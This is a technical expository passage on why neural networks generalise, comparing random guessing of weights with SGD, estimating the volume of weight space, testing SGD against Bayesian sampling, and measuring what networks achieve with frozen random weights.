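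Chiang and colleagues found this parity by comparing networks only within narrow ranges of training loss. Two networks that classify every training example correctly can still have different losses, because the loss also depends on how confident the answers are. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying all the weights by a constant greater than 1 raises this confidence without changing any answer, so Chiang and colleagues normalised each layer's weights before computing the loss. Most guessed networks had higher losses than networks trained with SGD. According to the slides, SGD would do "much much better" without the sorting by loss.

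Sorting by loss is reasonable if the aim is to compare equally good fits. But if SGD reliably finds low-loss solutions and guessing rarely does, then finding them is part of what the optimiser contributes, and a comparison sorted by loss leaves that contribution out.

For larger training sets and more classes, Chiang and colleagues used other methods without gradients, such as changing one weight at a time and keeping the change if it helped. These methods also generalised about as well as SGD. This is evidence that gradients are not essential for generalisation, but it does not directly support the volume hypothesis, as noted in the slides. A step-by-step search has its own bias and may not find solutions in proportion to their volume.

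### Was the gradient descent any good?

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison and traced the similar performance of random guessing and SGD to a poor starting point for SGD. Weights between −1 and 1 are very large for LeNet, so its outputs are large. As soon as the network classifies the training examples correctly, its loss is close to zero and the gradients almost vanish. SGD then stops making progress while the decision boundary is still close to some training examples.

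The scale of the weights does not affect how these networks classify images, so it makes no difference to guessing. Peleg and Hein could therefore improve the starting point for SGD without changing the guesser. With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7 and 2,000 networks per method, the average test accuracies were as follows.

| Method | Starting weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guess and Check | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 82.8% |
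| SGD | Uniform between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD | Standard (He) scale | 96.3% |

Networks found by guessing make more than four times as many errors as networks trained with SGD from a proper initialisation. Peleg and Hein also trained guessed networks further with SGD, which improved almost all of them, even though they already fitted every training example.

These results refute the claim that the optimiser contributes little, at least for very small training sets. Guessing still works much better than chance, since guessed networks that fit only 16 training images averaged 82.8% accuracy, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Most networks that fit the training images therefore generalise well above chance, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but SGD finds unusually good ones. How far gradient descent otherwise follows the prior over functions is a separate question.

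Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and colleagues normalised the loss, which was to divide the network's output by the product of the layers' weight sizes. This is fair between networks of the same shape but can mislead when they differ in width. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by the greatest rate at which it changed with the input at any training or test example. Wider guessed networks were more accurate at a fixed level of the original normalised loss but less accurate at a fixed level of the new one. Their average accuracy, which needs no normalisation, hardly changed with width.

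### Width and depth

Width matters for the dispute because wider networks usually generalise better in practice. If guessed networks also improved with width, the architecture could explain this. Peleg and Hein tested a multilayer perceptron, LeNet and a small residual network on digits and on photographs of birds and ships. As the networks became wider, those trained with SGD generalised better, while the generalisation of guessed networks mostly stayed the same, as did the probability that a random network fits the data. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from the optimiser. Guessed networks generalised worse with added depth, and SGD-trained networks generalised either worse or about the same, so they attributed the harm to the architecture. They limited their claim that depth is harmful to training with so few examples.

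In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, where the task is to recover a target matrix from partial information using the product of a network's weight matrices. They proved that networks found by guessing generalise worse as width grows and better as depth grows.

A small case without activations shows why this is plausible. Suppose the target has rows (1, 2) and (3, 6), and the learner is given every entry except the 6. The target has rank one, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, so a learner biased towards low rank will fill in 6. In a product of two very wide random matrices, each entry is a sum of many independent terms. By the central limit theorem, the four entries become independent Gaussian numbers, so a draw that matches 1, 2 and 3 gives no information about the fourth.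 In a product of many random matrices of fixed width, one direction grows much faster than the others, so the product is close to rank one. A draw that matches the three known entries will then usually have a fourth entry near 6.

Gradient descent is known to favour low-rank solutions in problems of this kind, so its success does not depend on how much volume they occupy in parameter space. This is a counterexample to the volume hypothesis as a general law. But matrix factorisation is a highly simplified model of a neural network, and the results on width and depth conflict with those from image networks.

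| Study | Effect of width on guessing | Effect of depth on guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues | Improves at equal loss | Not reported |
| Peleg and Hein | Almost none | Worsens |
| Alexander and colleagues | Worsens | Improves |
| Pakman and colleagues | Mostly improves slightly | Mixed |

The most likely explanation is that the effects of width and depth depend on the task. Extra layers make random functions more likely to match some kinds of target and less likely to match others, and a change that helps recover a rank-one matrix may worsen results on photographs.

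### Measuring volume without guessing

Direct guessing does not work for many more than 32 examples. With 600 examples in ten classes, a uniformly random labelling labels all of them correctly with probability 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Physicists face a similar problem when they count the microscopic arrangements of a material that have a given energy, and two groups have applied their methods to neural networks.

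Yang and colleagues (2026) used methods from molecular dynamics, the simulation of moving atoms, to estimate how much of weight space has a given training loss and test performance. According to Pakman and colleagues, in many of the models, among weights with low training loss, the volume was greatest at a test performance similar to or better than that of highly optimised SGD. This supports the volume hypothesis, although in one example the effect disappeared once the network was wide enough.

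Peleg and Hein had used very few examples and Yang and colleagues many, so Pakman and colleagues investigated the range between. Each weight in their networks is either −1 or +1, so volume can be measured by counting weight settings. The smallest network has 75,958 weights and therefore 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible settings. They aim to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q.

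They used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which Wang and Landau published in 2001. It starts with the same estimate of g for every combination of A and Q, then takes a random walk through the weight settings:

1. Flip a few weights, typically three to nine, and compute the new accuracies A′ and Q′.
2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or with certainty if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
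3. Multiply the estimate of g for the current combination by a factor f, which starts at about 2.718, and add one to that combination's visit count.
4. Once the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and reset the visit counts. Stop when f is extremely close to 1.

Suppose there are only two combinations, and one contains 1,000 times as many settings as the other. An ordinary random walk would spend almost all its time in the larger one. This algorithm raises its estimate for the current combination at each visit, which makes later moves into that combination less likely. The walk divides its time evenly only when the estimate for the larger combination is 1,000 times that for the smaller one, the correct ratio. The algorithm finds ratios rather than absolute numbers, but these are enough to locate the test accuracy at which networks with no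 training errors are most common. The number of these networks falls so steeply on either side of this peak that a successful random guess would almost certainly land close to it.

Pakman and colleagues saved time by running several walks in parallel over overlapping ranges of accuracy and occasionally exchanging networks between them. They considered only networks with at most five training errors and with test accuracies in a band about ten percentage points wide, which they placed around the peak by trial and error. The longest run still took 645 hours.

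### A gap that shrinks but remains

The table gives test accuracies in per cent for the smallest network. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing in ten classes. Full-batch gradient descent computes each step from all the training examples, and SGD computes it from a tenth or a sixth of them.

| Dataset | Training examples | Guessing | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
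| MNIST | 30 | 28.5 | 58.7 | 55.9 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6 | 83.2 | 78.3 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0 | 88.5 | 81.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1 | 76.5 | 69.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3 | 76.4 | 75.7 |

On MNIST, the gap between guessing and full-batch gradient descent shrinks from 30.2 points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. On Fashion-MNIST it shrinks from 27.1 to 9.1. Pakman and colleagues found a similar pattern with a deeper and a wider network, although the deeper network's gap on MNIST widened from 8.3 points with 300 examples to 12.6 with 600. They conclude that the optimiser's bias dominates when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate. The volume also became more concentrated as the training set grew, so guessed networks would differ less in test accuracy.

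This is a reasonable way to reconcile the earlier results, and *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* also reports that the volume hypothesis can fail when data are scarce. However, part of the narrowing of the accuracy gap is unavoidable, because two accuracies that both approach 100% must approach each other. With 30 examples, guessing on MNIST makes 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 it makes 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4. It also falls on MNIST, from 1.6 to 1.4, if guessing is compared with SGD. The evidence for convergence therefore depends on the measure, the dataset and the version of gradient descent.

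Gradient-based training did better in every comparison, including all those with 600 examples, where its lead ranged from 5.4 to 13.5 points across the three networks and two datasets. Better training could widen the lead. Gradient descent cannot adjust binary weights directly, so Pakman and colleagues updated hidden continuous weights and ran the network with the signs of those weights. The standard deviation between runs was as high as about ten points for SGD. Peleg and Hein's criticism of the first experiments also makes the quality of the gradient-based baseline worth checking.

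The networks are also small, with at most 151,862 weights, and unlike practical networks, they do not have continuous weights. The training sets had at most 600 examples, 1% of the 60,000 training images in MNIST. The trend and the results of Yang and colleagues both suggest that guessing might come close to gradient descent with the whole dataset, but three sizes of training set are too few to tell whether the gap would close or level off.

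## Does gradient descent behave like random sampling?

Two training methods can reach the same test accuracy and still produce networks that make different mistakes. Comparing the accuracy of guessed and trained networks therefore does not show whether training finds each function about as often as that function's share of weight space would suggest. If training does this, researchers could predict its outcome from the prior over functions and the data, without following the optimiser.

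### The Bayesian version and a weaker one

In its strongest form, the claim is that gradient descent draws weights from the Bayesian posterior. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, which measures how well a setting of the weights fits the data:

posterior density at θ ∝ ρ(θ) · e^(−L(θ))

Here ρ is the density of the initial weights and L is the loss summed over the training examples. If the likelihood is instead 1 for functions that fit every example and 0 for all others, each fitting function f has posterior probability P(f)/P(fit), as in Guess and Check.

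Gradient descent almost certainly does not behave exactly like random sampling from the posterior. Suppose the loss is ½(θ₁² + 4θ₂²), which is four times as steep in the θ₂ direction as in the θ₁ direction. Gradient descent with tiny steps shrinks θ₁ as e^(−t) and θ₂ as e^(−4t). By time t = 2, networks that started equally spread out in both directions are about 400 times as spread out along θ₁ as along θ₂. For networks sampled from the posterior with a very broad prior, the ratio is 2.

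Gradient noise could in principle make SGD behave like random sampling. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from the posterior if its noise were equally strong in all directions, did not vary across weight space, and had the right overall strength. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) says that SGD with a constant learning rate keeps moving around a minimum, and that with suitable settings the distribution of weights it visits approximates the posterior. But real gradient noise is stronger in steep directions, and even an ideal sampler would need unrealistically long to explore the whole weight space.

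For these reasons, Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, defend a weaker version that compares only separate regions of low loss. The chance that training ends in a region should be proportional to the prior probability of the neighbourhood around it, however the trained weights are spread out inside. They also show how to split the odds between two regions A and B:

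(chance of A)/(chance of B) = (volume of A)/(volume of B) × (concentration in A)/(concentration in B)

Concentration is the factor by which training has raised the average density of networks in a region. It starts at 1 everywhere, and the strong version requires it to stay equal for regions with equal loss. A weaker claim is that differences in volume outweigh differences in concentration. If region A has 10²⁰ times the volume of region B and training concentrates networks 1,000 times more strongly in B, training is still 10¹⁷ times more likely to end in A. The optimiser can therefore strongly favour some regions without changing where training is most likely to end, provided that volumes differ enormously.

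### A million trained networks

The main evidence for the claim comes from *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, in which Mingard and colleagues estimated both probabilities for the same functions. In the main experiment, a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units learned from 10,000 MNIST images to tell even digits from odd ones. The researchers identified each function by its labels on 100 test images, so about 10³⁰ functions could fit the training data perfectly.

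To estimate the probability that SGD reaches each function, they trained a million networks, each from a new random initialisation, stopped each one as soon as it classified all the training images correctly, and counted how often each labelling occurred. Randomly sampling networks until one fits 10,000 images is infeasible, so they approximated the posterior with the Gaussian process that describes an infinitely wide network. They conditioned it on the training labels and drew a million functions from it.

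The trained networks misclassified 1.88% of the test images on average, and the Gaussian process 1.61%. The two samples shared 913 functions, which accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the Gaussian process draws. A few tens of functions made up 90% of each sample, and the two estimates of a common function's probability usually agreed to within a factor of ten.

Mingard and colleagues found similar correlations for pictures of clothing, film reviews and measurements of the ionosphere. They found them with plain networks, convolutional networks and LSTMs, and with four variants of SGD. The match was less close for the reviews and the ionosphere data. On MNIST it became closer as the training set grew from 1,000 to 20,000 images.

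The agreement is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ suggests. Errors on different test images were nearly independent, so the probability of a whole labelling is roughly the product of the probabilities for each image. If only five of the 100 images were ever in doubt, only 32 labellings could occur. Two learners that tend to fail on the same few images would then give similar probabilities to most labellings. The agreement is still real, but it amounts to a match between about a hundred error rates, one for each image.

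The match also weakened sharply when Mingard and colleagues randomised 20% of the training labels. The average test error was then 13.4% for the trained networks and 5.80% for the Gaussian process. Functions that appeared in both samples made up 99.3% of the Gaussian process draws but only 24.3% of the trained networks. The researchers suggest that the posterior probabilities of different functions differ less when labels are noisy, so the optimiser's biases have more effect. This explanation fits the modest claim about volume ratios, but it also means the agreement depends on clean data.

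Some of the differences that they call second-order would matter to an engineer. With the optimiser Adam, raising the batch size from 32 to 512 increased the test error from 1.13% to 2.67%, and quadrupling the learning rate then reduced it to 2.14%. They reply that it is easy to confuse the question of why networks generalise at all with the question of how tuning makes them generalise better. A difference of 1.5 percentage points hardly matters for the first question, since a coin toss would misclassify 50%.

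### Larger models and learned features

All these comparisons substitute an infinitely wide network for the real one. The version used in the main experiment also treats the labels as the numbers −1 and +1 and requires outputs close to them, which is stricter than requiring the correct sign. Peleg and Hein, who randomly sampled real networks of finite width, found SGD far more accurate than random sampling, although they used 16 training images instead of 10,000.

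The substitution matters most for feature learning. Conditioning an infinitely wide random network on training data changes only the distribution of its last layer's weights, so the Gaussian process, like lazy training, learns no features. Its agreement with trained networks may therefore show only that these tasks don't require feature learning.

In online discussions, defenders of the result replied that a narrow network drawn at random until it fits the training data would have useful features in its hidden layers, because those layers help determine whether it fits. This is plausible, but an infinite-width calculation cannot test it. Others doubted that the result would hold for larger models, arguing that longer training gives gradient descent more opportunity to depart from random sampling. The method is hard to scale up because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of networks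 researchers have to train.

### The volume around a trained network

Scherlis and Belrose take one trained network and estimate the probability that a random draw from the initial distribution would land in a neighbourhood of networks that behave similarly. A setting of the weights belongs to this neighbourhood if the predictions never change by more than a small cutoff along the straight line from the trained network to that setting. They measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and usually set the cutoff at 0.01 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

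The simplest version of the estimator has three steps:

1. Choose a random direction in weight space.
2. Move away from the trained weights in that direction until the KL divergence reaches the cutoff, and record the distance r.
3. Repeat for many directions, average rⁿ, where n is the number of weights, and multiply by a known constant.

For the probability under a Gaussian initialisation, they also weight each point along the line by its Gaussian density.

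Estimating the volume from random directions works badly when n is large. In a network with a million weights, a direction in which r is 1% longer contributes about 10⁴³²¹ times as much to the average, so a few extremely rare directions determine the average and a random sample misses them. For an ellipsoid with 1,000 axes, half of length 1 and half of length 10, a typical direction gives a volume about 10³⁵² times too small. Scherlis and Belrose reduce the problem by sampling flat directions more often and then correcting for the uneven sampling. They find these directions from the record of squared gradients that Adam keeps during training.

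Large overestimates are very unlikely, because the chance of overestimating the volume by a factor of 10ᵐ is at most 10⁻ᵐ. The estimates are therefore best read as lower bounds, and nobody knows how far below the true values they are.

For Pythia 31M, a language model with about 31 million weights, the estimated probability is about 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10^8). The volume hypothesis concerns the ratio between regions that fit equally well, so this small probability does not count against it. The estimate corresponds to about 150 megabytes of information, but storing the weights at 32 bits each takes only about 124 megabytes, so the estimate is probably not a tight measure of what the model has learned. Either the true volume is much larger, or the Gaussian assigns low density to trained weights because they are larger than typical initial ones.

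The estimates are more informative when used to compare networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network normally on CIFAR-10 and "poisoned" another by also training it to perform poorly on a separate set of images. The poisoned network still reached a low training loss but generalised worse. It had the larger volume for much of training, probably because poisoning slowed its learning. Its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, when it began to overfit. The simple and improved estimators gave the same order at the end of training.

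This is evidence that volume and generalisation are correlated, as the volume hypothesis predicts, but not that volume determines where training ends. The poisoned network overfitted because its loss rewarded overfitting, so it doesn't show whether an optimiser tends to end in large regions rather than small ones. Scherlis and Belrose say that more research is needed to confirm or refute any specific version of the hypothesis. They suggest estimating the volume of the starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour, which would be almost the same as measuring the probability that the optimiser produces that behaviour.

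### How quickly the volume shrinks

The local learning coefficient is a related measure from singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many settings of the weights can give the same function. Let V(c) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of a local minimum. As c approaches zero,

V(c) ∼ c^λ

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. For the loss θ₁² + θ₂², the volume is the area of a circle, πc, so λ = 1. If the loss is θ₁² and θ₂ can take any value in a fixed range, the volume is proportional to √c, so λ = ½. Making c 100 times smaller divides the first volume by 100 and the second by only 10.

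Local volume is the size of a neighbourhood at a given cutoff, and λ measures how fast that size shrinks as the cutoff becomes stricter. If two regions fit m examples equally well, the region with the lower λ has a higher posterior probability, by a factor that grows roughly as m raised to the difference in λ. With 10,000 examples, a difference of 1 makes that region about 10,000 times as probable as the other.

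In a network with N weights, λ is N/2 if the loss rises in every direction like a bowl, but in practice researchers find lower values. Scherlis and Belrose found that the local volume of Pythia 31M grew with the cutoff at about the rate expected for a bowl. They suspect this is because they used KL divergence instead of the training loss, or because the Gaussian density limits the contribution of flat directions.

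### Functions that training cannot reach

An ideal Bayesian learner can find every function with nonzero prior probability if it has enough examples, but gradient descent can't. In forum comments on his 2026 essay *Deep learning as program synthesis*, Furman gives the example of pseudorandom functions, which cryptographers design so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish their outputs from coin tosses without a secret key. The weights of a large enough network can encode such a function and its key, so the function has some prior probability. But if ordinary training could learn the function from examples, it could also break encryption that relies on it.

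Parity is another example. Suppose the answer is "yes" when a hidden subset of the 100 input bits contains an odd number of ones. There are only 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets, so a little over 100 random examples are usually enough to identify the right one. But any two different subsets give the same answer on exactly half of all inputs. The accuracy of a network that computes the wrong parity therefore doesn't show whether its subset is close to the right one, and gradients are of little use when the hidden subset is large.

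These examples refute the strong version as a general law. It is less clear how much they matter for photographs or text, since nobody expects such data to look like encrypted messages. Guess and Check could not find these functions in practice either, because it would need far too many draws. Furman himself thinks there is a good chance that the Bayesian account provides about 80% of the explanation.

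On the remaining part, he also makes the more general point that two settings of the weights can compute the same function but have different gradients, so the next training step can take them to different functions. What a network learns early can therefore influence what it learns later, whereas a Bayesian posterior does not depend on the path that led to it.

The path also depends on the optimiser. In the MNIST experiments of Mingard and colleagues, Adam and Adagrad reached functions with very similar probabilities, as did RMSprop and Adadelta, but the two pairs differed noticeably. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam often generalise worse than plain SGD. Scherlis and Belrose suggest this is because adjusting the step size for each weight may partly cancel the architecture's uneven mapping from weights to functions, and with it some of the preference for simple functions. They did not test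 this idea.

### Is simplicity a reason to expect generalisation?

Even if training sampled perfectly from the posterior, this would explain generalisation only if the functions with high prior probability were good ones. The usual argument is that these functions are simple and that Occam's razor favours simple hypotheses. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the classical theorems favour a small class of models, whether or not its members are simple.

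For example, suppose we write down 1,000 random labellings of all possible inputs before seeing any data. Each is as complex as a function can be. But if one of them fits 230 training examples, we can be 99% confident that it is at least 95% accurate on new ones, because such a small class is very unlikely to contain an inaccurate function that fits by luck. Conversely, the functions sin(αx) have only one parameter, α, but together they can fit arbitrary labels on any number of suitably chosen points.

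Whether a single function counts as simple also depends on the language used to describe it, since a description that is short in one code can be long in another. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that the word "simplicity" is being used in place of a theorem that has not been proved. Furman gives a similar warning about singular learning theory, where it would be too quick to infer a simplicity bias from a preference for low learning coefficients alone.

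Bounds based on a prior are the obvious candidate for the missing theorem, because they apply to individual functions. The simplest such bound rearranges the formula for the number of examples needed for guessing. It limits the error of every function f that fits the training data in terms of P(f), where P is any probability distribution over functions fixed before seeing the data.

The bound holds no matter how the learner found f. It therefore applies to gradient descent as long as training ends at a function with a high enough prior probability, even if gradient descent does not sample from the posterior.

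However, this theorem does not depend on simplicity. It would hold equally for a prior that favours random-looking functions, provided one of them fitted the data. At most 1/p functions can have a probability of p or more, so the functions with strong guarantees again form a small class. Sterkenburg and colleagues make a related criticism of PAC-Bayes bounds, a more refined family of results of this kind. These bounds are tight only if the models that fit are compressible under the prior, which depends on an assumption about the data.

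This objection seems right, but it counts against the word "simple" more than against the prior claim. Its defenders could instead say that real data tend to come from functions that random networks produce with high probability. They could test this by estimating P(f), without defining simplicity.

Researchers would still need to explain why real data have this property. Sterkenburg and colleagues consider several possible answers without endorsing any. The world itself may be simple, or people may collect and sort data in ways that leave simple patterns in them. Or each domain may have its own structure, such as the statistics of natural images, in which case any explanation would apply only to that domain.

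The bounds also assume that new examples come from the same source as the training data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that a preference for simple functions can do harm when the source changes. They model a learner that minimises the number of bits needed to describe the model plus the number needed to correct its predictions. Suppose that recognising water birds by the water behind them takes 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while recognising the bird itself takes 1,100 bits and 0.1 bits per example. The background shortcut needs fewer bits in total up to 2,500 examples, after which the learner switches to recognising the bird. With far more data, it may switch again, to a more complex model that exploits peculiarities of the training environments and fails in new ones. In tests on coloured digits,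 Marty and colleagues found that trained networks switched between kinds of features in the order this calculation predicts.

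## How much can a network do with random weights left unchanged?

When training changes every weight, it is hard to tell how much the random initial weights contributed. Researchers can measure this more directly by keeping most or all of the random weights fixed and training something else, such as the last layer, the encoding of the inputs, or the choice of which weights to delete. Some of these networks perform surprisingly well, although the trained part often contributes more to performance than its size suggests.

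### Training only the last layer

In the simplest version, r hidden units keep their random weights for good, and the output ψᵢ(x) of each one is a random feature. The network computes

f(x) = u₁ψ₁(x) + … + uᵣψᵣ(x)

and training adjusts only the outgoing weights u. This is as easy as fitting any linear model, but f can still be a complicated function of x. Rahimi and Recht proposed the method in 2007 as a cheap alternative to kernel methods. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, trace the idea back to the random connections in Rosenblatt's perceptron of the 1950s, and insect brains and the cerebellum may use something similar.

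The three hidden units of the network worked out by hand at the start of this subject show why random features help. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" when the two inputs have opposite signs. No straight line can separate the two classes below, because the "yes" inputs and the "no" inputs have the same midpoint, (0, 0), but after the random layer a flat boundary can separate them. The last column adds the first unit's output to twice the third unit's output and subtracts 1.

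| Input | Correct answer | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | no | 0 | 1.1 | 0.3 | −0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | no | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| (1, −1) | yes | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |
| (−1, 1) | yes | 0 | 0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The layer has moved four points from a plane into three dimensions, where they no longer lie in one plane. A flat boundary can split four such points into two classes in any way, and the same is true of any n points that span n − 1 dimensions. A nonlinear random layer with many more units than there are training examples will usually spread the examples out enough for this. Such a boundary exists even when the labels are random, so its existence does not explain generalisation.

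For some targets, random features also give a good approximation on new inputs. Yehudai and Shamir prove that if the target is a suitable average over random units, the error with r random features shrinks in proportion to 1/√r, so quadrupling the number of features halves the error. Polynomials belong to this class, but the number of features needed grows exponentially with the degree.

### A single unit that random features cannot match

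Random features are limited even without an activation. Let the target be w* · x, where w* has length 1 in d dimensions, and let each feature be wᵢ · x for a random direction wᵢ. A linear combination of r features can only represent the part of w* that lies in the r-dimensional space spanned by the wᵢ. On average, that part has a fraction r/d of the squared length of w*. With 500 features in 1,000 dimensions, the features therefore cannot represent about half of the target, whereas a learner that could adjust its features would need only one, aligned with w*.

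For a target with a ReLU, the cost can become exponential. Yehudai and Shamir consider a single unit ReLU(w* · x + b*) with Gaussian inputs, weights of length d³ and a suitable bias. They prove that if a combination of random features matches this unit with a mean squared error of at most 1/50, then with high probability

r × (largest |uᵢ|) ≥ e^(cd) / (200d⁴)

where c is a positive constant. Either the number of features or the size of the outgoing weights must grow exponentially with d. The features can even be the outputs of deep random networks, as long as their typical size is not itself exponential in d.

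The proof relies on a function that oscillates like a sine wave along one direction. In many dimensions, a wave along a random direction has almost no correlation with any function chosen in advance, so a moderate number of random features with moderate weights cannot add up to the wave. But about 6d² ReLU units can add up to such a wave. If random features could match each of those units, they could also match the wave, so they must fail on at least one unit.

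Gradient descent can easily learn a single ReLU unit from Gaussian inputs, so any theory in which the hidden units keep their random weights, including the theory of lazy training, leaves out something that ordinary training can do. However, the theorem requires very high accuracy. If we shrink the target so that its weights have length 1, the permitted squared error shrinks to 1/(50d⁶). Rougher approximations may need far fewer features and are often good enough to classify an image correctly. This may be why kernel methods can do fairly well on CIFAR-10 without learning features.

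### Rescaling random features

Random features become much more useful if training can adjust them at every layer. Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to mean 0 and variance 1 over a batch of examples, then multiplies it by a trainable number γ and adds a trainable number β. Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, froze all other weights of residual networks, including those of the output layer, at their random values and trained only γ and β.

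In a network of 110 layers, γ and β make up 8,300 of the 1.7 million parameters. Training them alone gave 69.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.3% for training everything. Accuracy rose with the number of random features, from 48% with 14 layers to 82% with 866. On ImageNet, a network of 200 layers included the correct class among its top five guesses for 32% of the images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.

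The number of trainable parameters does not fully explain these results. When Frankle and colleagues trained two randomly chosen weights per feature instead of γ and β, accuracy was 17 to 21 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and never exceeded 4% on the five-guess measure for ImageNet. Training only the output layer of the 200-layer network gave 2.7%, although this layer has more than ten times as many parameters as γ and β together. Training the output layer along with γ and β raised the best ImageNet result to 57%.

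Rescaling is partly a way of selecting features. In the 110-layer network, 27% of the trained γ values were within 0.01 of zero, compared with 4% under normal training. Setting these values to exactly zero did not change the accuracy, so training had effectively disabled about a quarter of the network's random features.

This result is good evidence that random layers contain features useful for image recognition. It is weaker evidence that training normally relies on those features, because 82% is well below what the same kind of network reaches when all its weights are trained. The method also saves little computation, since the gradients still pass through the whole network.

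### Moving in a few random directions

Instead of choosing which parameters to train, researchers can let all the weights move, but only in a few random directions. If the network has D weights with starting values w₀, they set

w = w₀ + Aθ

where A is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and train only the d numbers in θ. In 2018, Li and colleagues found that about 750 directions were enough for a plain network with 199,210 weights to reach 90% of its normal accuracy on MNIST.

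In *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) repeated such experiments with many values of d, using image networks with 20,500 to 272,500 weights. The chance of reaching a given training accuracy rose sharply from 0 to 1 at a threshold value of d. This threshold was a small fraction of D and rose with the target accuracy.

Their explanation is geometric. Two planes through the same point in three-dimensional space always share at least a line, because 2 + 2 is more than 3, while two lines through that point usually share nothing else. In general, two random subspaces of dimensions d and d₂ meet beyond their common point if d + d₂ is greater than D. The set of weights with low loss is not a subspace, but a quantity called its Gaussian width, ω, can stand in for one. It measures how far the set extends in a typical direction, after projecting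 the set onto a sphere of radius 1 around the starting point. The threshold is then approximately

d* = D − ω²

For Li's network, this formula would give an ω² of about 198,460 out of a possible 199,210. Low-loss weights lie in so many directions from the random start that a small random subspace will almost certainly contain some of them.

This agrees with Amari's argument that a sufficiently wide random network is always close to a solution, but it does not show that the low-loss region has a large volume. Gaussian width is closer to a measure of how large a region looks from outside than of its volume. A thin sheet of paper, for example, has almost no volume but fills most of the view from a short distance away.

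Larsen and colleagues also trained all the weights for 4, 8 or 16 steps before restricting the network to a random subspace. At high accuracies, more initial training lowered the threshold. In the geometric picture, this training moves the starting point closer to the low-loss region, so the region spans a wider angle from that point. A few steps of normal training can therefore give a better starting point than the random weights.

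### Training only the embeddings of a transformer

A transformer looks up each token's vector in an embedding table and adds another vector for the token's position. After the last layer, an unembedding table converts the result into scores for the possible next tokens. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, trained only these tables and left the attention and feed-forward layers at their random starting values. They used four tasks:

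- **Modular addition:** given two numbers from 0 to 198, output the remainder when their sum is divided by 199.
- **Needle in a haystack:** read up to 30 pairs of a marker and a value, followed by one of the markers again, and output its value.
- **Decimal addition:** add two ten-digit numbers, with all digits in reverse order.
- **Parenthesis balancing:** decide whether a string of up to 60 parentheses is balanced.

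The table gives the median test accuracy over ten runs for two-layer models. "Frozen" means only the embedding and unembedding tables were trained.

| Model | Width | Modular addition | Needle in a haystack | Decimal addition | Parenthesis balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen transformer | 16 | 1.3% | 7.5% | 26.6% | 87.3% |
| Frozen transformer | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fully trained transformer | 16 | 97.2% | 12.0% | 67.5% | 100% |
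| Fully trained transformer | 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92.3% |
| Fully trained LSTM | 1,024 | 100% | 99.5% | 53.0% | 100% |

The wide frozen transformer solved every task, but it needed training on the input side to do so. When only the unembedding table was trained, which makes the rest of the model a set of random features, the wide model scored 0.4% on new modular sums (about the same as guessing), 17.7% on the needle task and 27.3% on decimal addition.

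Zhong and Andreas explain the success by what they call subspace selection. A wide random layer acts differently on each low-dimensional subspace of its inputs, and the embeddings can place the tokens in a subspace where the random layers happen to carry out the required calculation. In modular addition, ten directions accounted for 72.9% of the variation in the frozen model's embeddings, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for 2.8%. The calculation was therefore spread over many neurons rather than confined to a small subnetwork.

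Frozen transformers do poorly on calculations that need many dimensions, as they should if this explanation is right. Zhong and Andreas trained the embeddings of a frozen transformer of width 512 to imitate another random transformer. The frozen transformer could imitate very narrow targets, but the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then to 32.

Memorisation was also difficult for frozen transformers. The task was to learn an arbitrary value for each pair of numbers from 1 to 512. At width 128, a fully trained transformer memorised 80.54% of the values and a frozen one 4.53%. The frozen model also stored less information per trainable parameter, at 0.41 bits compared with 2.88 for the fully trained one.

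On TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, a frozen transformer of width 512 reached a loss of 2.64, while fully trained models reached 1.35. The frozen model had about ten million trainable parameters but performed only about as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. Its stories were mostly grammatical and stayed on topic but made little sense. Making the frozen model four layers deep instead of two did not help.

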